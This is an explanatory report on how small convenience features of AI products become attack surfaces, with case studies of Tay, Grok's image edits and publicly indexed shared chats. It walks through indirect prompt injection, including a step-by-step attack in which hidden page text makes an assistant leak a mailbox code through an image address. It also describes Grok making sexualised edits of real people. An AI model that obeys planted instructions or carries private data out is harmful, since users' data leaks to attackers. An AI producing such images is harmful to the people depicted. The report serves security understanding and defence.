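# Small convenience features as the main attack surface of AI products

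## How AI products are built from a model and its features

An AI product such as ChatGPT, Claude or Microsoft 365 Copilot consists of a large language model and a lot of ordinary software around it. The model takes in text (and, in many cases, images and sound) and produces text. The surrounding software does everything else, such as opening a web page, showing a picture, remembering a preference or sending an email. Each of these functions is a feature. Many are minor, added to save the user a step or two.

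Minor features matter for security because they can let outside text into the product and data out. Security specialists call the full set of such points the attack surface. In many documented incidents since 2016, someone used a minor feature to steal data or cause abuse while the model worked roughly as its developers intended. These incidents depended on the feature's affordance, which is what it lets people do, whether or not its designers intended it. In November 2026, for example, researchers took chat data out of ChatGPT through its preview of HTML, the code that web pages are written in, and got past the restrictions of the product's Lockdown Mode, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026). A patch has since closed the hole.

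### The model and the product

Tool use, which lets a model trigger actions in other software, shows the division of labour most clearly. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a page of its developer documentation, describes it as a loop. An application sends the model the user's message and a list of available tools. The model replies with a structured request that names a tool and supplies its inputs. In Anthropic's words, the model "never runs anything on its own". Software outside the model runs the operation, such as a database query or a file write, and adds the result to the conversation as text. The model reads the result and either requests another tool or writes its answer.

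Features that few people think of as tools work the same way. When a picture appears in an answer, the model has only written a line of text containing the picture's address, and the browser or app has fetched it. When an assistant "remembers" that a user is vegetarian, software has saved a sentence and supplies it to the model in later conversations. So for anything to happen outside the conversation, the model has to write something and software has to act on it. Developers can set exact rules for the software, but they can only make the model's output more likely to be what they want.

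### Indirect prompt injection

Microsoft (2025), in an account of its own defences, describes how an attacker can influence the model's output. When a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page, the product adds the page's text to the user's request and passes both to the model. An attacker who controls the page can put instructions in it, perhaps in white letters on a white background so that the user never sees them, and the model may follow them. This is called indirect prompt injection because the attacker never touches the product, and the victim brings the text in by using the assistant normally. An email, a shared document or the result of a tool call can carry the instructions just as well, so any feature that lets an attacker's text reach the model is an entry point.

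The idea dates from February 2023, when *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues) demonstrated it against Bing's chatbot and code-completion tools. One route was a convenience feature, a sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser that let the chatbot read whatever page the user had open. Text on the page could steer the chatbot even when it was invisible to the user.

Prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions planted in content such as a web page, takes its name from SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a form on a website and the database runs them. Programmers prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security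 Centre, argues that language models have no equivalent remedy. A model receives one sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and predicts the next token. Developers can label the untrusted part of the sequence or train the model to give it less weight, but he argues that the underlying technology still doesn't separate instructions from data. He doubts that anyone will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection.

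Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, give the point a mathematical form. Imagine an ideal observer who sees the model's internal representation of a piece of text and has to guess whether it came from the trusted developer or an untrusted source, each being equally likely. The observer's lowest possible error rate is

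½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 if the two sources produce identical distributions of representations to 1 if the distributions have no overlap. At 0 the observer is tossing a coin. Only at 1 does the error vanish. But words like "you" and "write" occur in instructions and in ordinary documents alike, and the model starts by converting each word into the same numbers wherever it came from, so there is always some overlap.

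Pant and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that an overlap remains deeper inside the model, where context changes those numbers. Their proof also rules out only perfect prevention. If TV were 0.98, the ideal observer would be wrong one time in a hundred, and a model that good at telling sources apart might be quite hard to fool.

Measurements suggest that the better models are hard to fool, though not hard enough. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3% of the time. Attempts succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models may do better. Still, an attacker can easily send thousands of emails, so a failure rate that would be fine for most software is uncomfortable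 here.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, several universities and elsewhere, concludes that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce security in the system around it. The theorem does not rule this out, because it does not cover systems in which a separate mechanism outside the model decides whether a tool may run. Microsoft similarly designs its products on the assumption that some prompt injections will succeed, and it counts an injection as a vulnerability only if it has some security impact on the user. Whether a successful injection does any harm depends largely on which features it can reach.

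### Three conditions for data theft

The software developer Simon Willison (2025) writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that an attacker can steal data through an assistant that has access to private data, takes in untrusted content, and can communicate with the outside world.

Ordinary features give AI assistants access to private data and expose them to untrusted content. The private data comes from chat history, memory, uploaded files and connectors, which link an assistant to another service such as email or a code repository. Untrusted content comes in through web browsing and any feature that summarises incoming mail or opens documents from other people. Both are hard to avoid, because an assistant that could read neither its user's files nor the web would not be very useful.

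The third condition is easier to overlook because many features that meet it do not look like communication. Willison points out that loading an image or offering the user a link to click is enough. A feature that can carry data out of the product is an exit channel, and moving private data to someone who should not have it is exfiltration. A single email connector can meet all three conditions because it holds private messages, strangers can write to it, and it may be able to send email.

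Willison lists 17 cases of this kind between April 2023 and June 2025, in products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic, xAI and others. Vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the exit channel and not by making the model harder to fool. The eleven attacks that *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses point the same way. Some involved excessive permissions and some a misled human, but in every one of them information flowed somewhere it should not have gone. (The researchers picked the eleven as representative examples, so this is not an estimate of how common such leaks are.)

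The three conditions concern data theft, but an attacker can also do harm without stealing data, using only a feature that acts in the user's name. Microsoft describes assistants that an attacker could trick into emailing phishing links to the user's colleagues or running commands on the user's computer.

### How a web address carries data out

Suppose an assistant can read a user's email, and the user asks it to summarise a hotel's web page in which an attacker has hidden instructions.

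1. The product fetches the page and gives its text to the model along with the user's request.
2. The hidden text asks the model to look up a booking code in the user's mailbox and to end the summary with a picture. The picture's address is to consist of the name of the attacker's site followed by the code.
3. The model writes the summary and, below it, the address with the code inside. So far the attacker has nothing. The code is in a line of text on its way to the user's screen.
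4. The chat window treats that line as a picture to display, and the user's browser asks the attacker's site for it.
5. The site's server writes the requested address into its log, as web servers commonly do. The attacker opens the log and reads the code.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) sums up the mechanism by noting that a web address "can carry more than a destination".

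The theft is complete at step 4, whatever the site sends back. A browser has to send the server the name of the picture it is requesting, and here that name is the secret. Scanning the reply for anything malicious would find nothing, since the reply plays no part in the theft. Encrypting the connection does not help either, because the attacker's server is the intended recipient. Attackers who managed to insert a script into a web page have long used image requests to steal the visitor's login cookie. With a language model, a sentence in plain English can replace the script.

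Any feature that requests the address delivers the code in the example, whether it is a picture, a link preview in a messaging app, a tool for reading web pages or a plain link that the user clicks. An attack is one-click if the victim has to click a link, and zero-click if it needs nothing from the victim beyond normal use, as when a picture or preview loads automatically. PromptArmor, a security company, notes that a preview makes the same type of network request as a click, so the data can leave as soon as the assistant has replied. *EchoLeak* (2025) describes a zero-click attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that used an automatically loaded image.

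### Who makes the request, and what can stop it

The usual way to stop the browser at step 4 is a content security policy, a rule that a website sends with its pages to limit the sites from which they may load images, scripts and other content. Medley and West explain in *Content security policy* that it works as an allowlist, which blocks every source not listed, and that it has a separate setting for images. Without a policy, the browser loads images from anywhere. A policy that permitted images only from the chat product's own servers would have prevented the theft of the booking code, even though the model had written the address exactly as the attacker wanted.

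The security researcher Johann Rehberger reported this kind of image leak to both Microsoft and OpenAI in 2023. As Rehberger recounts in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Microsoft addressed it in Bing Chat by adding a content security policy that May. OpenAI added its first countermeasures in December, but the ChatGPT apps for macOS and iOS lacked them for a time. These measures are quite different from the prompt fixes that Willison describes as typical.

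A content security policy also has gaps. W3C's *Content Security Policy Level 3* (2026) recommends it as an extra layer of defence, not the first. The standard warns that a page which blocks all images, scripts and fonts can still leak data through other kinds of request unless the policy also sets a default for them. The policy also applies only to requests the browser makes. It has no effect on a server-side fetch, in which a company's server requests the address instead of the user's browser. Many products work this way, including Anthropic's web search and web fetch tools. If the policy permits a site whose server will fetch any address it receives, an attacker can also route the secret through that site, and the browser will allow the request because the site is permitted.

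Allowlists have a similar weakness when they list whole sites. Many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere, and OpenAI points out that a check of only the first site misses where the request ends up. OpenAI therefore has ChatGPT load an address automatically only if a separate web crawler, with no access to anyone's conversations, has already found that exact address in public. The crawler would not normally have found an address containing a private booking code. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes a further step for cases where an assistant would pass on something it learned in a conversation. The product either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request. Embrace The Red considers the crawler check a significant improvement that still lets small amounts of data through. The check also doesn't stop the injection itself,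 so the hidden text can still steer the model towards any other feature available to it.

### Harm without hidden instructions

Some incidents involve no injection. Sometimes users openly abuse the product, as when people told Microsoft's chatbot Tay to repeat offensive sentences in 2016. In other incidents nobody attacks anything, and users expose their own private information by mistake. *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of share buttons, which created links to private conversations that search engines could then find. Making the model more resistant to injected text would not have helped those users.

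The cases that follow therefore include open abuse and accidents as well as attacks with hidden text. Each case meets two criteria. First, the incident would not have happened in the same way without a minor feature, or with a stricter version of it. Second, someone, usually the researchers who found the flaw or the company that fixed it, documented the mechanism well enough to trace it from the entry point to the harm.

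## Tay's repeat command and Grok's image edits

Microsoft's Tay and xAI's Grok both had public accounts on Twitter, now called X. In 2016, users got Tay to post slurs. Nearly ten years later, users got Grok to undress strangers in photographs. In both cases, users asked openly, without hidden text or stolen data, and the bot's account published the result.

### What Tay repeated and what it made up

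Microsoft launched Tay, a bot that wrote in the style of a young American woman, on Wednesday 23 March 2016. Fortune (2016) reported at the launch that Tay would get smarter as more people talked to it, and would record conversations to adapt to each person. Within hours the account was posting racist messages, some copied from users and others written by the bot, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Microsoft began deleting posts the next morning, took Tay offline that day and apologised on the Friday.

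The easiest way to make Tay say something was to type "repeat after me". Tay would then post any words the user gave it, as Walker explained in *The Internet Turns a Chatbot Into a Nazi* (2016). On Twitter, Tay's replies were public posts from a Microsoft account, so the command let users publish whatever they liked under Microsoft's name. Anyone who saw only the reply, or a screenshot of it, saw no sign that someone else had written it. The command would have been harmless in a private chat, because users would only have seen their own words repeated.

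Tay also produced offensive posts that nobody had dictated. The Washington Times (2016) reported that when a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered "It was made up". Asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, it replied with a comment about Hitler. Zeus News quotes two posts about Caitlyn Jenner, one admiring and one transphobic, and notes that no one had asked Tay to repeat either. A retrospective in the AI Incident Database attributes such replies to Tay's ability to learn from the people who talked to it. Microsoft had also built the bot partly from public data, so some of the language may have been there from the start. These accounts give no count of dictated or undictated posts, so it is unclear how much of the damage came through the repeat command.

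On the Thursday, a Microsoft spokesperson blamed a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". The next day Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, wrote in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) that the team had filtered Tay's output, run user studies and prepared for many kinds of abuse, but had made a critical oversight for this specific attack. Lee did not say what the oversight was (Vanian, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*, 2016).

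It remains uncertain whether Microsoft's engineers wrote the repeat command or Tay picked it up from conversation. Walker calls it a "poorly conceived piece of programming", and it worked with any words, which suggests a fixed rule. But Walker was judging from the outside, and Tay did learn from its users. The answer matters for the repair, since engineers can delete a rule they wrote more easily than behavior the bot has learned. It matters less for the risk, because in either case the product posted a stranger's words to a public account without adequately checking them.

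Two earlier bots had each failed through one of Tay's weaknesses, the first by learning from strangers and the second by repeating them on request. NDTV's *Not Just Microsoft's Tay* describes Bot or Not?, a 2014 game in which players guessed whether they were talking to a person or a program. The program learned from its conversations and went wrong after the game became popular on Reddit. In 2015 Coca-Cola launched a bot that retweeted messages from fans, and Gawker Media got it to retweet passages from Hitler's *Mein Kampf* (Fortune, 2016). Experienced bot designers said at the time that Microsoft should have seen the takeover of Tay coming, according to Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots*.

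Microsoft's earlier success in China, where 15 million people had been talking to its chatbot Xiaoice, may have misled the company. After Tay failed, some coverage described Xiaoice as the kinder of the two bots.

### How Grok edited strangers' photos

xAI launched Grok in November 2023 and added an image and video generator, Grok Imagine, in August 2025. The generator had a "Spicy" mode for sexual content. Within two weeks a coalition of fifteen groups asked US authorities to investigate it. At that stage it was a standalone app with some friction for anyone who wanted to use a real photo, according to Winters (2026), in *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok*, a letter from the Consumer Federation of America.

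City of Baltimore's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit against X and xAI, describes two easier ways of editing images, both available on X by the end of December. An "edit image" button let users alter a picture in an existing post or one they had uploaded. They could also tag the @Grok account in a post and type what they wanted.

Suppose a woman posts a holiday photo. A stranger replies to it, tags @Grok and asks for the same picture with her in a bikini. X's software passes the photo and the request to the image model, which makes a new version. The @Grok account then posts that version publicly under her original photo. This can take a few seconds. The software never requests the woman's consent, and she may find out only when she sees the picture.

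The button launched on 29 December, but it did not start the trend by itself. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) draws on 50,000 requests to Grok for images, collected from 25 December to 1 January, and reports that 95% of the mentions of @Grok were replies to other people's posts. Baltimore dates the sharp rise in such images to mid-November, when xAI released Grok 4.1, which had better image editing. Musk then promoted the trend by sharing a Grok picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December, after which Grok's output surged to nearly 600,000 images a day, according to The New York Times' *Musk's AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days*.

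### How many images

The most widely quoted estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. It drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok posted on X between 29 December and 8 January. An AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised. Applying that share to all the images gives an estimate of 3,002,712 sexualised images, which The Decoder reproduced in *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

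The group also estimated that about 23,000 images generated over the eleven days appeared to depict children. The estimate is based on 101 such images in the sample, a count reported in Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*. With so few images, sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and classifier mistakes could widen it.

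Some people, however, were using Grok to edit pictures of themselves. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reported in January that adult content creators appeared to account for a sizable part of what was visible in Grok's feed. The Center counted sexualised images whether or not they were consensual. It did not look at the original photos or the requests, and it did not try to establish consent, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. The three million is therefore an upper figure for abuse during those days, and nobody has published a good estimate of how much lower the true number is.

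Counts that used other methods also found that the problem was very large. The New York Times conservatively estimated that at least 41% of Grok's image posts over nine days, or 1.8 million, most likely contained sexualised images of women. It left out men and children, which explains part of the gap between the two totals. AI Forensics looked at 20,000 images without filtering for content and found people in minimal clothing in 53% of them. About 8,500 different users had requested those images. Genevieve Oh, a researcher who studies deepfakes (realistic fake images of real people), counted the @Grok account's posts for 24 hours from 5 January. TechSpot reported that Oh found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressing images an hour, compared with an average of 79 an hour for the other leading websites for such material combined.

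### X's restrictions

On 9 January, X limited Grok's image generation on its site to paying users. Baltimore's lawyers object that this put the most controversial tools behind a paywall and left the danger in place. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) similarly argues that a paywall affects who can ask for an edit, but the tool still needs rules for which edits to allow.

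On 14 January, X announced that Grok's account would no longer alter images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, whether or not the user paid. AI Forensics recorded a fall in such edits on X by 13 and 14 January and took it as a sign that some safeguards were working. The New York Times found that Grok now largely ignored requests for bikinis but would still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The new limits did not cover Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private.

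The existing pictures were also difficult to remove. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still publicly visible in posts. Deleting a post did not delete the image file, which remained available to anyone with its direct web address, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

Later checks still found gaps. Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when the user said outright that those people had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that such material was still on the platform. Virginia's investigators say they got inconsistent results shortly before the state sued in November.

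### Regulators and courts in late 2026

No regulator or court in the main British, European and American cases had reached a final decision by early December 2026.

Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act. It is examining, among other things, whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to the service, according to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026). In October Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and the handling of complaints, and set aside the duties specific to children without making findings on them. Ofcom promises another update before the end of the year in its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It could fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

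Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* reports that Ofcom cannot investigate the standalone Grok service for producing illegal images, because the Online Safety Act does not cover images made that way. The Act applies to X because people share content with one another there. The same picture can therefore fall within Ofcom's remit if @Grok posts it on X, but not if someone only generates it in the Grok app.

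The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that X had published three annual risk reports, none of which mentioned Grok as a potential risk. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have assessed Grok because it is part of X or a closely related system. If platforms can decide which features belong in a risk report, they can leave out the ones most likely to cause trouble. A separate EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect in the first week of December.

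American authorities have mostly turned to consumer protection law. Baltimore sued in March. On 23 November, Oregon and Virginia filed separate suits against SpaceX, which had bought xAI earlier in the year, and its related companies. All three accuse the companies of misleading the public about Grok's safeguards. Oregon also argues that offering the tool without adequate safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice. A company spokesperson replied that abusers had deliberately broken the terms of service and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards", and that the company had acted promptly to tighten them (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*).

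The company's account doesn't match the requests well. AI Forensics found that "her", "put", "remove" and "bikini" were among the most common words in them. Some users may well have worked hard to get around safeguards, but many in those weeks only had to ask for the edits they wanted.

### Should the model have refused?

One objection to treating Grok's image edits as a feature problem is that the model should have refused indecent requests. Any image generator can receive them, and other companies train their models to refuse or add filters to block them. If xAI had done the same, the button would have been a harmless way to edit images.

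Much of this is right. Reliable refusal would have prevented most of the worst images, including those of children, which no one's permission could make acceptable. Oregon alleges that Grok lacked adequate filters on both requests and finished images, and describes such filters as standard in the industry. Grok's responses in the Reuters tests are especially hard to excuse, because the user had told it that the person pictured did not consent, which was reason enough to refuse.

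Refusal is less useful when the right answer depends on information in neither the photo nor the request. A swimwear seller might want to change the bikini in her own picture, and a stranger might ask for the same edit to the same picture to humiliate her. The model could receive identical inputs in both cases, so it would have to refuse both, which is roughly what X chose on 14 January, or accept both. Musk wrote that day that Grok was supposed to allow upper-body nudity for imaginary adults but not for real ones. That rule requires the model to judge whether a face belongs to a real person, which it may get wrong.

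X's software was better placed to handle consent because it had a record of which account had posted a photo and which was asking to change it. If X had let people edit only photos from their own posts, it would have blocked most requests of the kind AI Forensics collected, even if the model had refused nothing. In January, 35 state attorneys general asked for something similar. According to the Washington State Attorney General, their demands included that X let users control whether Grok can edit their content.

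Such a control doesn't always protect the person in a photo, who is often not the person who posted it. The edit button also accepted uploads, so a determined abuser could save someone's picture and upload it again. But that would take longer than typing a reply, and much of the abuse seems to have been casual.

Public posting did further harm, unrelated to the model's judgement. In a private app, an abuser who makes a fake image still has to decide to share it and find somewhere to post it. On X, the @Grok account published it immediately, often where the victim and her followers could see it. Everyone else in the conversation could also see and reuse the prompt. By early January, "put her in a bikini" had become a trend in public threads.

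It is hard to say how much of the volume this explains. Oh's comparison is some evidence for it, because the other leading websites also carried undressing images but posted far fewer than Grok. But X has hundreds of millions of users, its owner was promoting the trend, and Oh's count included pictures that were merely suggestive. Grok Imagine had existed since August without producing so many images, which points to the move into X's public feed, but xAI had also upgraded the model in November.

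Grok's own app and website might have offered a cleaner test, but there is no public count of the explicit images made there. Grok would make far more explicit images there than on X, so its refusals were weaker. The results stayed private unless someone shared them, whereas on X other people could see them.

The lawsuits also raise the possibility that the company foresaw the misuse of Grok's image edits. Microsoft said it had failed to foresee a particular attack on Tay. The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot's generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) reports Virginia's allegation that Grok's makers removed standard safeguards to win users, and Winters calls the outcome the result of "foreseeable and purposeful choices". The courts have not yet tested those claims. If they are true, better foresight would not have helped much, because the company already knew what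 people would do with the feature and released it anyway.

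## Shared chats that appeared in search engines

Grok's account on X published its pictures automatically, but most chatbots keep a conversation private until the user presses a share button. In 2025 many people who pressed one did not realise how public the result could be, and some of their conversations became searchable without an attacker or a mistake by the model. At the end of July, a Google search returned nearly 4,500 ChatGPT conversations, some about addiction, abuse or mental illness, according to Fast Company's *Google could be reading your ChatGPT conversations. Concerned?*

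### How a chat became a search result

ChatGPT normally shows a conversation only to the person logged in to the account. When that person presses "Share", ChatGPT copies the conversation to a new page with its own web address. Anyone with the link can open the page, according to OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*. Later messages do not appear there unless the user updates the copy.

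The page has no password, so anyone who learns the address can read it. Guessing the address is impractical, since Anthropic's *Public links for shared chats* describes Claude's share addresses as long random strings. But search engines run crawlers, programs that follow links and record the pages they reach. If someone posts a share link on a forum, a crawler can find the chat and the search engine can add it to its index. All of a product's share addresses begin the same way, so searching for that common part then brings up a long list of strangers' conversations.

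A website can keep a page out of search results by putting a "noindex" instruction on it, which the major search engines obey. ChatGPT let users decide whether search engines could list a chat. The share window contained a small checkbox labelled "Make this chat discoverable". A subtle line of text beneath it read "Allows it to be shown in web searches", according to The Keyword's *OpenAI removes an option that lets ChatGPT chats appear in Google search*.

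The option probably dates from late April 2025. Windows Central's *ChatGPT chats won't show up on Google anymore* compares two archived versions of an OpenAI help page. On 26 April, the page said that search engines did not index shared links. By 28 April, it said that users could turn indexing on. Search Engine Land reports that OpenAI released the option quietly and intended it to spread useful knowledge from people's chats.

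OpenAI withdrew the feature on 31 July, after Fast Company's report. Dane Stuckey, the company's chief information security officer, called it a short-lived experiment that had created "too many opportunities for folks to accidentally share things they didn't intend to", as quoted in Malwarebytes' *OpenAI kills “short-lived experiment” where ChatGPT chats could be found on Google* (2025).

### What the chats contained

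As Fast Company had suspected, its count was incomplete. A researcher soon collected nearly 100,000 indexed conversations, according to 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google*. The conversations included discussions of confidential contracts and relationship problems, along with many requests for LinkedIn posts.

The most careful study of such material is by Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbot Confessions*. In August 2025 they collected shared chats from search indexes and web archives and used a language model to look for private data in 100,342 of them. About 87,000 came from ChatGPT and the rest from Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot. The model found private data in 8,131 conversations (8%), most often locations and personal details such as names. Health details appeared 327 times, and passwords, access keys and similar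 credentials 250 times.

Most of the 9,623 findings were minor, but the study rated 2,231 of them as high or critical risks. The 8% figure is approximate. In a test against human reviewers, the model missed 31 of the 100 conversations in which the reviewers saw a problem and flagged 14 of the 100 in which they did not. It also too often treated city names as private.

In long conversations, 60% of the private details appeared in the last quarter of the conversation. Mollaeefar and colleagues suggest that people may become less guarded as they go on, although a problem may also need more detail by then. When a sharing feature copies the whole conversation, a user who wants to show a friend one good early answer also publishes everything that came after it. OpenAI now lets users share a single response in some cases.

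### Why deletion came too late

Nearly 50,000 ChatGPT conversations soon disappeared from Google's index, according to Digital Digging's *ChatGPT Confessions gone?* (2025). But Google says in MediaPost's *Google Responds To Reports That AI Chats Leak Into Search* that only a site's owner can take a page off the web, and that a page missing from Google may still appear in other search engines.

Users could delete their own share pages, but not copies that other people had made. Digital Digging found 110,000 ChatGPT conversations in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public store of old web pages. The Irish Times' *Thousands of ChatGPT conversations accessible online despite efforts to erase them* (2025) describes one from an Egyptian who wanted help writing critically about the country's authoritarian regime. Digital Digging thought the details in that chat could identify the writer.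 The Wayback Machine's director said at the time that OpenAI had not asked him to exclude such pages, and that he would probably agree if it did.

Copies would have remained elsewhere even if OpenAI had asked, because other people were downloading the chats. In *I scraped every public LLM chat so you didn't have to*, julian-b (2025) gathered 143,142 share links from six assistants and found identifiers for Amazon cloud keys and an access token that appeared to work in their contents. In *SHARECHAT*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used the archive to build a research collection of 142,808 conversations and tried to remove personal information from it.

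A later collection, *sharetrawl* (2026), held 244,484 conversations from nine assistants by September 2026, including 114,198 from ChatGPT and 80,297 from Grok. Access requires the maintainers' approval, and they will remove a conversation if a participant asks. But the participant has to know the collection exists and supply the chat's original URL, which may be hard for someone who deleted the link a year ago.

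### Grok's links and Meta's feed

Three weeks after OpenAI withdrew its option, Forbes (2025) reported that Google had indexed more than 370,000 Grok conversations, by Google's own estimate. Grok's share button also created a link, but it had no checkbox and made every shared chat available to search engines without warning users. Fortune (2025) found medical and psychological questions, business details and at least one password in the results. Digital Digging had noticed Grok chats quickly disappearing from Google in early August, but any clean-up under way then was still far from complete when Forbes published its report.

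Meta's AI app had a public "Discover" feed that exposed users' chats even without a search engine. In June 2025, people were posting confessions, medical information and legal problems to it. Some seem to have thought that the share button saved a chat privately, according to Android Authority's *Meta AI’s public feed is a gold mine of accidental oversharing* (2025). ChatGPT's share pages did not show who had written them, but people logged in to Meta's app with their Instagram or Facebook accounts, and a reporter for 404 Media could easily connect almost all of the chats to real people.

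Meta said in its defence that posting took several steps, which it had intended to add some friction. Extra steps only help if they show people where the chat is going. Mozilla Foundation complained in *Meta* (2025), a petition with more than 10,000 signatures, that the app had no clear icons or familiar cues to show that a chat was about to become public.

Meta then added a pop-up between the share button and a second button marked "Post to feed". Its wording was much plainer than before: "Prompts you post are public and visible to everyone." Engadget's *Meta warns users to 'avoid sharing personal or sensitive information'* reported that the pop-up seemed to appear only the first time someone shared, and that the feed now showed fewer text conversations. By early July, Mozilla was describing the mandatory warning as brief and asking Meta to make it permanent.

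### Had ChatGPT users agreed?

Stuckey stressed that ChatGPT users had opted in by choosing a chat to share and then ticking a box. His point has some merit, since the box was not ticked by default and the line beneath it mentioned web searches. OpenAI also warned users not to share sensitive information and let them delete their links. Anyone who read the whole window saw an accurate description of what would happen.

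The checkbox probably kept many chats out of Google, too. ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users in mid-2025, far more than Grok, yet counts of its indexed chats range from 4,500 to about 100,000, compared with 370,000 for Grok. These counts are rough and come from different methods, but the gap is what one would expect if most people who shared a ChatGPT conversation left the box unchecked.

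The box's location was a problem because people opened that window to get a link for a friend or colleague, or to keep one for themselves. CPO Magazine compares such a link to one for a Google Doc, which people think of as at least semi-private. There, "discoverable" could easily mean that the friend would be able to find the chat. The text that ruled out this reading was the least prominent on the screen, and Windows Central suggests that some people tick boxes out of habit without reading the text beside them.

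Some users probably ticked the box by mistake. One had described their sex life, their family history and what they believed was post-traumatic stress disorder in precise detail, and is unlikely to have wanted an audience. But researchers and reporters read the chats without asking users what they had understood, so nobody knows how many made this mistake. Many of the conversations were harmless, and some users may well have been happy for strangers to read them.

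The evidence that consent matters to people is better. Tran, Lu and colleagues, in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users, and 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. Respondents also judged imaginary cases in which someone obtained their chats. Asking for consent, making the chats anonymous and removing personal details each made a case more acceptable. Whether the recipient was a hospital or a technology company had no detectable effect. The survey did not cover share buttons, but it suggests that users would care a good deal about whether they had understood a box they ticked.

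The opt-in defence also covers only part of the exposure. Many of the chats were in the Internet Archive by June 2024, about ten months before OpenAI's help page first mentioned the option, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1186* (2025). Those users had pressed "Share", but the opt-in box did not yet exist. Even for the chats that appeared in Google, OpenAI said it withdrew the option because people were sharing things by accident.

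### The same problem at Claude in 2026

A year later, over the weekend of 25 July 2026, Reddit users found that a particular Google search returned a long list of shared Claude conversations. Nolan (2026) reports in *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot* that some contained names, addresses and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets. Nolan also notes that Claude chats had been exposed in 2025.

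Claude's share screen had no "discoverable" option to misread. TechSpot reported that the screen displayed a notice that anyone with the link could view the chat, but no clear warning about search engines. Anthropic replied that people control what they share, and that a link can reach a search engine only after someone posts it publicly. The security expert Bruce Schneier summed up this position as "it's not their problem" (*Some Claude Chats Are Searchable on Google*, 2026).

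But someone other than the chat's author may post the link. Anthropic acknowledges on its help page that a person who receives a link privately can pass it on or post it.

Anthropic's settings may also have contributed. Search Engine Journal's *Indexed Claude Chats Show Why Disallow Is Not Noindex* checked the share pages on 27 July and found two protections that conflicted. The pages carried a noindex instruction, which tells search engines to leave them out of results, but the site's robots.txt file told crawlers not to open them. Google can list an address it has seen elsewhere without opening the page, and it can't read a noindex instruction on a page it doesn't open, so the instruction would have worked better without the robots.txt block. The chats had already left Google's results before the check, so it is uncertain whether the same settings were in place when Google first listed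 them.

Removing the chats from Google again fixed only part of the problem. Many of the links still worked. On the Monday afternoon, Google was also still listing Claude artifacts, the documents and small apps that people make with the assistant, including business plans and a clinical trial plan (Axios' *Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search* (2026)). Users publish artifacts separately from chats, so they have to withdraw them separately.

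Anthropic now advises people to "treat a public link as public". That is sound advice, but both Anthropic and OpenAI offer their business customers something safer. A link from a ChatGPT business workspace opens only for members of that workspace, and Claude's Team and Enterprise plans show shared chats only to signed-in users with permission. A crawler cannot sign in, so it cannot read the chat even if someone posts the link in public. Neither company lets people on personal plans restrict a link to particular recipients. Such a restriction would make sharing less convenient, because recipients would need an account.

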